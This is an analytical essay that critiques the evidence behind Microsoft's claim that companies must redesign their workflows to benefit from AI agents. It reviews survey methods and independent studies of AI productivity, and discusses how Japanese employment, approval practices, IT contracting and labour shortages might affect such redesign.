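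The team simplified the workflows before switching on the agents, so it could have measured the cycle time between the two steps. Microsoft published no such figure, and it didn't give the original cycle time in days or explain how it selected the workflows. If the 75 percent comes from the two best of the six, the average could be much lower. The team also didn't compare the results with a similar workflow that got agents without being simplified, and the advice depends on that comparison.

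### Customers and sellers in the same review

Some of Microsoft's other examples fit the redesign argument less well. Employees at Premera Blue Cross, an American health insurer, have built more than 900 agents, one of which cut the work on a contract exhibit from 30 to 45 minutes to about three. Premera trained its staff and set limits on what they could build, but Microsoft mentioned no change to the surrounding process. The agent was apparently worth having just because it sped up an existing task.

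At Kantar, a marketing data firm, staff used to wait three days for a letter confirming their employment. An agent now returns it in 120 seconds. Writing such a letter doesn't take three days, so nearly all of the old delay must have been waiting for someone in human resources to get to it. The agent removed both that wait and the work of writing. Microsoft can fairly call this a redesign, since a person no longer handles each request, but the change came with the agent, and Kantar did not necessarily have to reorganise anything first.

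The consulting organization EY divides purchasing work between an AI agent and people according to risk. The agent negotiates with suppliers and creates purchase orders for low-cost, low-risk transactions, while people validate the results and take over difficult cases. The agent has supported a little over 200 transactions since a pilot in October 2025, and EY expects 1,500 over the next year. These numbers are small for an organization of EY's size, which suggests that handing decisions to agents is slow even for a firm that advises others on it.

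Microsoft's sales team matched its agents to different kinds of seller, and Microsoft reported 9.4 percent more revenue per head in the pilot group. This is one of the few results in the review that involve money and a comparison group. However, according to the footnote, the data are from January to June 2024 and compare 687 sellers with colleagues who made little use of Copilot. Two of the five agents Microsoft named, Researcher and Analyst, came out in 2025, so they can't have contributed. And if the most capable sellers were also the keenest to try new software, they would have brought in more revenue even without Copilot.

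### The 2026 Work Trend Index

For broader evidence, Microsoft relies on the survey in the Work Trend Index. The research firm Edelman Data x Intelligence questioned 20,000 knowledge workers online, 2,000 in each of ten countries, between 18 February and 7 April 2026. The survey included only people who used generative AI at work, some of them less than once a month, so it can't show whether better-organised companies persuade more of their staff to start using it.

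Japan was one of the ten countries, but the global report contains no separate results for it. Each country contributed the same number of people, so Japan makes up a tenth of every global average. Those averages are a poor guide to any one country. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) put the share of "Frontier Professionals" in India at 32 percent, twice the global 16 percent. The other nine countries must therefore average about 14 percent, and Japan could be well above or below that.

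Frontier Professionals are individuals who may or may not work at a Frontier Firm. Microsoft defined them as people who used agents for complex work, routinely redesigned their workflows and took part in shared, repeatable practices. Eighty percent of them said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 percent of all AI users. The difference could come from redesigning workflows or from using agents in an advanced way, since everyone in the group did both. Comparing advanced users who redesign their workflows with advanced users who don't would have been more informative.

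Microsoft also grouped respondents by how ready they and their organizations were for AI. It placed 19 percent in a "Frontier" group that was high on both and 16 percent in a group that was low on both. Another 10 percent had strong skills but an unsupportive organization, 5 percent had the reverse, and half were in between. Microsoft concluded that workers are ready for AI but their organizations aren't.

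The method can't really support that conclusion, because Microsoft defined high and low relative to the median respondent. Half of respondents are below the median for organizational readiness by definition, and still would be if every employer doubled its support for AI. If Microsoft had simply divided people at the two medians, the group with strong skills and weak support would have to be the same size as the group with weak skills and strong support, because each would be half the sample minus the people above both medians.

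The difference between 10 and 5 percent therefore comes from where Microsoft set the boundaries of the middle group and how the scores are spread. Those boundaries may have changed. GeekWire reported that the middle group contained 42 percent of AI users, while Microsoft's report now gives 50 percent.

### How Microsoft arrived at 67 and 32 percent

The survey's best-known finding is that organizational factors account for 67 percent of the reported impact of AI, and individual factors for 32 percent. Microsoft calculated each respondent's impact score from their answers to questions about what AI had done for them. Topics included creativity, new kinds of work, better first drafts, collaboration, career prospects and whether AI made them more likely to stay at the company. The score includes no measured output, such as hours worked, errors or sales.

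Microsoft then used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to try to predict the score from 29 factors. Ten described the organization, nine described the individual's attitudes and behaviour, and ten were demographic or background factors, such as job level, industry and country. To see how much the predictions depended on a factor, Microsoft shuffled that factor's values among the respondents and measured how much worse the predictions became.

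The 67 and 32 percent are presumably each category's share of the total loss in accuracy, which leaves about 1 percent for demographics. They measure how well some answers predict others. If AI saved the average respondent five minutes a week instead of five hours, the shares could be the same. One of Microsoft's captions nonetheless omits the word "reported" and attributes 67 percent of "AI's real impact" to organizational factors.

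The model explained 68 percent of the variation in impact scores among respondents whose answers were not used to build it. This is a very good fit for a survey of attitudes, and overlapping questions may be part of the reason. Microsoft's measure of company culture includes whether people are confident in their ability to use AI, while its measure of individual mindset includes how confident the respondent feels using it. Moving confidence from one category to the other could change their relative weight in the results. The impact score has a similar problem, because someone who likes their employer will probably rate its culture highly and also say they are likely to stay.

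### From association to cause

Each respondent answered the questions about their company, attitudes and benefits in the same 20-minute questionnaire. A person who tends to give high ratings will give them to both the manager and AI. The influence may also run the other way, since employees who get a lot out of AI have more reason to think well of their employer's AI policy.

Differences in how well companies are run could produce the same pattern even if everyone answered accurately. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, half work at well-run companies, where 80 percent have a manager who supports AI and 70 percent benefit from it. The other half work at badly run companies, where only 20 percent have such a manager and 30 percent benefit. In this example, the manager's support makes no difference within either kind of company.

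Of the 500 workers with supportive managers, 400 are at well-run companies and 100 at badly run ones, so 280 + 30 = 310 benefit, or 62 percent. Of the 500 without supportive managers, 70 + 120 = 190 benefit, or 38 percent. A survey would show a 24-point gap, but a company would gain nothing by training its managers to support AI.

Microsoft anticipates part of this objection. It notes in its methodology that all the variables were self-reported at the same time, and that the results are "statistical associations, not causal effects". It also checked the ranking with two other kinds of model, which put the categories in the same order, and it included industry, country and job level among the factors. These checks make it unlikely that the finding depends on the choice of model or on a few enthusiastic industries. They don't control for the quality of a company's management, which affects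 both its support for AI and much else that its employees experience.

A separate Microsoft survey from July 2025 has the same weakness. Employees whose managers actively used AI reported 17 points more value from it and 30 points more trust in agents. Microsoft called these differences a "lift", which implies that the managers caused them. Of the 1,800 people surveyed, 1,339 were managers or more senior leaders, so only about a quarter were ordinary employees.

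Even if the 67 percent did measure cause and effect, it would mostly be evidence for the organizational factors that Microsoft names, which are culture, manager support and talent practices such as training, rather than for process redesign. A closer measure of redesign is whether a company has documented, repeatable workflows for its agents, with rules for handing work to people. Only 25 percent of Frontier Professionals and 14 percent of other AI users reported this for their organization as a whole. An employer could score highly on culture and manager support without changing a slow approval process, such as one where every proposal waits eight days for four signatures.

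## Independent evidence on redesign, and conditions in Japan

The idea that a new technology is worth more to a company that reorganizes around it long predates AI agents. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used detailed data on American firms to study computers, reorganized workplaces, and new products and services. They found that each of the three was worth more to a firm that also had the other two.

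Complementarity has an exact definition. Let V(a, r) be a company's output, where a is 1 if the company uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and r is 1 if it has reorganized and 0 if it hasn't. AI and reorganization are complements if

V(1, 1) − V(1, 0) > V(0, 1) − V(0, 0).

AI and reorganization are complements if reorganizing adds more at a company that has AI than at one that doesn't. Suppose a company produces 100 with neither, 104 with AI alone, 106 with reorganization alone and 115 with both. Reorganizing adds 11 with AI and only 6 without it, so the two are complements. If the company produced 110 with both, reorganizing would still be a good idea, but it would add 6 with or without AI.

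A full test needs four groups of similar companies, one for each combination, preferably with companies assigned at random. Most studies compare only two of these groups.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the trial followed 7,137 workers at 66 large companies that had not yet redesigned their work around AI. About half of the workers, chosen at random, received Copilot for at least six months.

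Three of the four authors work at Microsoft Research, and the fourth is at Harvard Business School. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies, and the data are Microsoft's telemetry. The paper is closely connected to the seller, but it includes several results that would not help Microsoft's marketing.

The telemetry recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not what they wrote. The table shows the main results. "Regular users" are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

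| Measure | Average before | Effect of receiving a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, per week | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Blocks of time free of email, per week | 26.2 hours | 1.4 hours more | 4.0 hours more |
| Teams meetings, per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time to finish a shared document | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |
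| Time to finish a document edited alone | 158 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed, per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

The 1.3 hours is an average over everyone who received a licence, including the 10 percent who never used it. To estimate the effect on regular users, the researchers essentially divided this average by the share of workers whom the licence turned into regular users, which the published figures imply was about 36 percent. The result is about 3.6 hours (1.29 / 0.36), or 31 percent of the time people had spent on email. This method assumes that the licence saved no time for people who used Copilot less often. If it saved them a little, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high, but the 1.3-hour average still holds.

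Workers spent less time on email without any reorganization, while answering about as many conversations as before and no more slowly. How they used the extra hours is unknown, so the time saved doesn't show that they produced more.

People used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarize a meeting, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. For workers who received a licence, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in meeting time runs from roughly zero to ten extra minutes a week, so a noticeable average saving is very unlikely.

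Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is demand. If Copilot makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them or move other work into them, which would cancel out any time saved. The second is coordination. A worker can change how she handles her inbox alone, but she can't shorten a meeting unless the other participants agree.

The researchers favour coordination as the explanation, because they also found no change in the time spent in recurring meetings. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which is almost the only change a person can make to a meeting alone. Some other evidence fits this explanation less well. Regular Copilot users finished shared documents about three days sooner, which was the clearest effect on documents, but there was no clear effect on documents that people edited alone. The researchers suggest that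 shared documents take longer and so leave more time to save, and that Copilot may have helped people keep up with colleagues' edits.

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should change work more for people whose close colleagues also have it. The researchers split the workers into two groups by the share of their close colleagues who had Copilot and found no significant difference between the groups. This was a weak test because even in the group with the higher share, only 37 percent of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

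An average change of zero can also result from changes in opposite directions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related Microsoft paper on 56 companies, found that meeting time rose significantly at some companies and fell significantly at an equal number. The demand explanation therefore remains possible.

How much people used Copilot depended heavily on their company. At one company the average worker used it in 6 percent of weeks, and at another in 75 percent. A worker's company explained 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for the worker's earlier habits and under 5 percent for the industry. Training or management could be the reason, but the researchers couldn't observe either.

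The trial is therefore compatible with Microsoft's argument for redesign but doesn't test it, because redesign wasn't randomly assigned to companies. The trial also used the 2023 version of Copilot, an early chat assistant. An agent that can propose a new meeting time to everyone and rebook the room might overcome some coordination problems that this version couldn't.

### Gains without redesign

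Several studies found clear gains where companies simply added AI to existing work. In the best-known one, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a customer support operation that introduced an AI assistant in phases, which let them compare staff who had the assistant with staff who were still waiting for it. Staff with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, according to the summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the less experienced staff gained the most. Fourteen percent more issues per hour means about 12 percent less time per issue.

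The Chinese internet company Alibaba tried a similar assistant with its own customer service staff. The assistant worked mainly in the first stage of a chat, helping staff diagnose the problem and suggest a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff were also faster in the later stages, when they no longer had its help. Customers also had less to do and sent fewer pictures to explain what was wrong. A better start seems to have improved the rest of the conversation without any change to the process.

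AI has also raised sales this way. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomized trials with millions of users and products at an online retailer. The effect of generative AI on sales ranged from nothing detectable to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on the workflow. The four successful uses were together worth roughly 5 dollars per consumer a year, and neither product returns nor customer ratings got worse. The gain depended on how much better AI was than the retailer's previous methods. A company with poorly translated product pages, for example, could gain a lot from AI without changing its organizational structure.

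These results are consistent with the earlier example of a proposal that spends eight days waiting for signatures. In a support chat, one employee usually handles the customer's whole problem, so AI speeds up nearly the whole process. Redesign probably matters more when work passes between many people, as it does in much of a large company's head office.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a second Alibaba experiment. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The first group got the new software and the new role on the same day, so the experiment compares V(1, 1) with V(0, 0) in the notation above and cannot separate the effect of the redesign from that of the tool.

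Alibaba normally pays by the number of chats, and it kept paying supervisors this way for chats suitable for AI, whether or not the agent handled them. Paying only for chats that people wrote themselves would have given staff a good reason not to use the agent.

### Studies of company results

*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, describes the trial closest to a direct test of redesign, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to use them. A random group also got case studies of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where Koning helps run a lab.

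The companies that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the other companies and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted no more staff and almost 40 percent less outside investment. Both groups had AI, so access to it can't explain the differences.

Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of companies, and a few large gains can raise an average even when most companies gain nothing. For example, if each group had 100 startups, 90 startups in each group might earn 1,000 dollars each. If the other ten earned 20,000 dollars each in the first group and 46,000 in the second, average revenue would be 2,900 dollars in the first group and 5,500 in the second, or 1.9 times as much.

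The researchers also gave companies information about reorganizing but didn't make them reorganize. Those companies spent time thinking about AI while the others learned about business in general, so a list of good uses for AI, with no advice about structure, might have worked as well.

These startups are much smaller than the companies in the Nikkei 225. One participant went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, with four customers. A company that small can invent its process as it goes, whereas an old manufacturer has to replace a process that thousands of people know and that mostly works.

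Evidence on older companies is less encouraging. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a preliminary 2025 paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, combines US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 with performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. AI in that period was mostly software for prediction and image recognition, not generative AI.

Factories that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use was associated with 1.3 percent lower productivity, measured as output relative to all inputs. A second method, designed to better isolate AI's effect, estimated a loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the skills for it, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Over the next four years, early users that survived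 grew faster on average than other businesses, though looking only at survivors makes the later results seem somewhat better than they were.

Older factories suffered most of the loss. About half of their loss was linked to abandoning structured management practices that had been working well, of the kind common in lean manufacturing. This supports the view that organization affects the results of AI, but it also suggests that a company can lose valuable practices when it redesigns work around the technology. Many Nikkei 225 companies are old manufacturers, and some helped invent lean manufacturing.

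European results look better. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, used data on more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States. It estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large companies, and investment in software, data and training increased them.

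To separate the effect of AI from the effect of being a good company, the researchers used adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI. This works only if American adoption is linked to European productivity solely through European adoption, but industries where American firms adopt AI quickly may be improving quickly everywhere for other reasons. In any case, the 4 percent is an average over all kinds of adopters, so it doesn't measure what redesign adds.

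### McKinsey's 2026 survey

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly three-quarters of the companies with the best results from AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The consulting firm McKinsey, which sells advice on this kind of redesign, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June and published the results in August.

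McKinsey calls a company a "high performer" if its respondent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described AI's value as significant. Only 92 respondents qualified, and 1,429 didn't. If "nearly three-quarters" is taken as 73 percent, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| | Redesigned workflows | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performers | 67 | 25 | 92 |
| Others | 357 | 1,072 | 1,429 |
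| Total | 424 | 1,097 | 1,521 |

In the same data, about 16 percent of the companies that redesigned were high performers, compared with 2 percent of those that didn't. The difference is large, but most companies that redesigned still weren't high performers. These percentages are approximate because McKinsey weights responses by the size of each country's economy.

Even the difference between 16 and 2 percent may not be an effect of redesign. High performers also spent more on AI, and their leaders were about twice as likely to show commitment to it. A company with good early results can also afford to redesign more. A single respondent at each company reported its profits, redesign and leadership, and Microsoft's Work Trend Index has the same weakness.

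In the survey, wider use of agents had not yet led more companies to report an effect on profit. The share of large organizations that were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Over the same year, the share of respondents who said AI had made at least some contribution to their organization's operating profit stayed about the same, at 37 percent, and the share of high performers stayed at about 6 percent.

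The effect on profit may have grown even though the share stayed at 37 percent, because a company where AI's contribution rose from 1 to 4 percent counts once in both years. Still, a flat share is hard to reconcile with the idea that large gains follow soon after adoption. Eighty percent of the respondents who used AI at work said that it made them more productive, so many people seem to be saving time that never shows up in the accounts. Redesign might remedy this, but it is also possible that the savings are small or that AI costs reduce them. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

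### Results in Japan so far

Japanese data show a similar pattern. IPA, the government-affiliated technology agency, concluded from its 2026 survey that companies use AI mainly to do existing work faster and more efficiently, and less to create new value. Many companies noticed some effect, but few said it met or exceeded their expectations, according to IPA's *国内企業の DX 動向・AI 活用動向のポイントを公開* (2026).

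This preference for efficiency predates AI agents. *DX 動向 2025*, an IPA paper (河野, 2025), compared 1,535 Japanese companies with 509 American and 537 German ones. Japanese companies were more likely to report that digital projects had cut costs, and less likely to report higher sales or profits. More than 70 percent had projects aimed at growth, but those projects produced results less often than the ones aimed at efficiency. It isn't clear whether the companies' structure held the growth projects back or whether growth is simply harder to achieve than lower costs.

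*Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reports that 34 percent of workers in Japan's machinery industry used AI at the end of 2025. On average, they used it for 12 percent of their tasks, with an efficiency gain of 20 percent and an overall productivity effect of 4 percent.

Multiplying the average share of tasks done with AI, 12 percent, by the average gain, 20 percent, gives only 2.4 percent. The effect among AI users is higher, at 4 percent, probably because people who use AI for more of their tasks also gain more from it. Suppose one worker uses it for 4 percent of tasks with a gain of 5 percent, and another for 20 percent of tasks with a gain of 35 percent. Their averages are 12 and 20 percent, but their overall effects are 0.2 and 7 percent, which average 3.6 percent. About a third of workers in the industry use AI, so a 4 percent effect for them comes to about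 1.4 percent across all workers.

Japan may also see the early dip in productivity. *AI技術開発とビジネス・ダイナミズム* (乾, 金 and 権, 2026), a study from RIETI, a government-affiliated economic research institute, uses patents to identify companies that develop AI. These companies were more productive in the medium and long term, but their productivity fell temporarily around the time they introduced the technology. Their share of highly skilled workers rose and their number of subsidiaries fell, so reorganization and AI went together, though the researchers make no claim about cause. Companies that patent AI are also unusual, and a company that buys agents from Microsoft may find the transition easier.

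### Long-term employment and broad jobs

Large Japanese companies have traditionally hired graduates for a career rather than for a particular job. They move employees between departments every few years, define their duties broadly and rarely dismiss them, partly because the courts make dismissal difficult.

This could make redesign easier. If an agent takes over expense claims, the company can move the clerks to other work without negotiating new job descriptions. People who don't expect to lose their jobs also have less reason to hide that a day's work now takes an hour.

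But broad jobs often include tasks that nobody has written down. An agent needs instructions for them, and the person who knows, for example, why the Nagoya branch gets its own form may have moved to another department. A company that can't easily cut staff also saves little money when agents free up employees' time, unless it finds better work for those employees. Long-term employment therefore makes redesign more necessary, as well as easier in some ways.

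The OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* analyses a mid-2024 survey of 22,000 workers in Japan, which found that only 8.4 percent used AI at work. Regular employees were more likely to use it than part-time, temporary and other non-regular workers, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. People with routine, repetitive tasks used it less. The OECD connects this with earlier evidence that Japanese companies have tended to give such tasks to non-regular workers instead of automating them. The tasks that are easiest to give to an agent may therefore belong to non-regular workers, who have the least say in how the company redesigns its work.

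Moving people to new work also requires training, and Japan seems to do less of it than its reputation suggests. *AI 時代のデジタル人材育成* (荒川 and 河野, 2025) cites a seven-country survey in which Japan ranked low for both on-the-job training and self-study.

### Approval by circulated document

In many Japanese companies, an employee who wants to buy something or change a procedure writes a proposal called a *ringisho*. It passes from one manager to the next, and each approves it with a seal or electronically. By the time the last manager approves it, everyone affected has seen it, which can make the decision quicker to carry out.

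The system has one real advantage for agents, a written record of who approves what. An agent can check a proposal for missing information before it goes out for approval, much as BIPROGY's agent does. Once the record is electronic, a company can also see where proposals get stuck.

The obvious disadvantage is the waiting. If seven managers each take a day on average, a proposal needs seven days. If all seven receive it at once, it still takes more than a day, because the company has to wait for the slowest. Under a standard assumption about random waiting times (that they are independent and exponentially distributed), the average is

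1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 days.

So sending the proposal to everyone at once would save more than four days. Cutting the list to three managers who still approve in turn would take slightly longer, at three days, and would cause much more offence.

A redesign of the approval process itself needs approval, including from the managers who would lose their place as approvers.

This condition has the least data behind it of the four. Surveys of AI use in Japan usually cover which tools companies have and which departments use them, rather than how long a proposal waits for approval. Circulated approval could plausibly hold back Japanese companies in particular, but large companies elsewhere have slow approvals too.

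### Outside IT contractors

Roughly seven in ten of Japan's IT specialists work for IT suppliers rather than for the companies that use the systems, while in the United States the split is closer to the reverse. Many large Japanese groups also keep their IT staff in a separate subsidiary. This is common enough that IPA's *2025年度ソフトウェア動向調査 単純集計グラフ* (2026) gives such subsidiaries their own category when classifying companies.

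An outside supplier can help with redesign because it has seen how other customers do the same work. It can also use one team to introduce agents at several companies, which helps when specialists are scarce. But if each change needs a new specification and quotation, a company will struggle to change its process every few weeks as it learns what an agent can do. A supplier that charges by the hour may also have less incentive to simplify the work.

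Tools such as Agent Builder reduce this dependence for small agents, because employees can build them without an engineer. But an agent that posts accounting entries still has to connect to the core system, and the people who understand that system often work for the supplier.

The clearest data are on the shortage of people inside companies. 荒川 and 河野 report that 85.1 percent of Japanese companies lack people who can lead digital change, a much higher share than in the United States or Germany. According to the OECD, the most pressing shortage in AI is of employees who combine experience of the workplace with basic knowledge of AI. A company needs such employees for redesign because they know both why a step exists and whether an agent could do it. A contractor can supply the knowledge of AI but rarely has long experience in, for example, the company's purchasing department. These findings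 don't establish whether contracting out caused the shortage or companies turned to contractors because they couldn't find the people.

### Labour shortage

Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and companies that can't hire have a strong reason to let agents take over work. Employees and unions may also object less if nobody is competing for the jobs. But redesigning work takes experienced employees' time, which a company badly short of staff can't spare.

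The OECD found that employees at companies with a moderate labour shortage used AI more than employees at companies with enough staff, but those at companies with a severe shortage did not. The OECD warns that this doesn't establish a cause. A severe shortage may prevent companies from introducing AI, or companies that introduced it may have gone from a severe shortage to a moderate one.

The labor shortage is also in jobs that most office agents can't do. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Economic White Paper 2026* (2026) reports severe shortages in construction and nursing care, but more job seekers than vacancies in clerical work. It also reports signs that AI is beginning to replace some clerical tasks, especially routine ones.

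The shortage could still give a large company a reason to redesign if agents free office staff for jobs it has trouble filling, such as visiting customers or running a warehouse. Japan's broad job descriptions would make such a move easier than in countries where people are hired for one job. But the Cabinet Office also notes that pay rises little over a career in many non-clerical occupations, especially in services. A 45-year-old clerk whose reports an agent now writes would therefore have little reason to volunteer for such a job.
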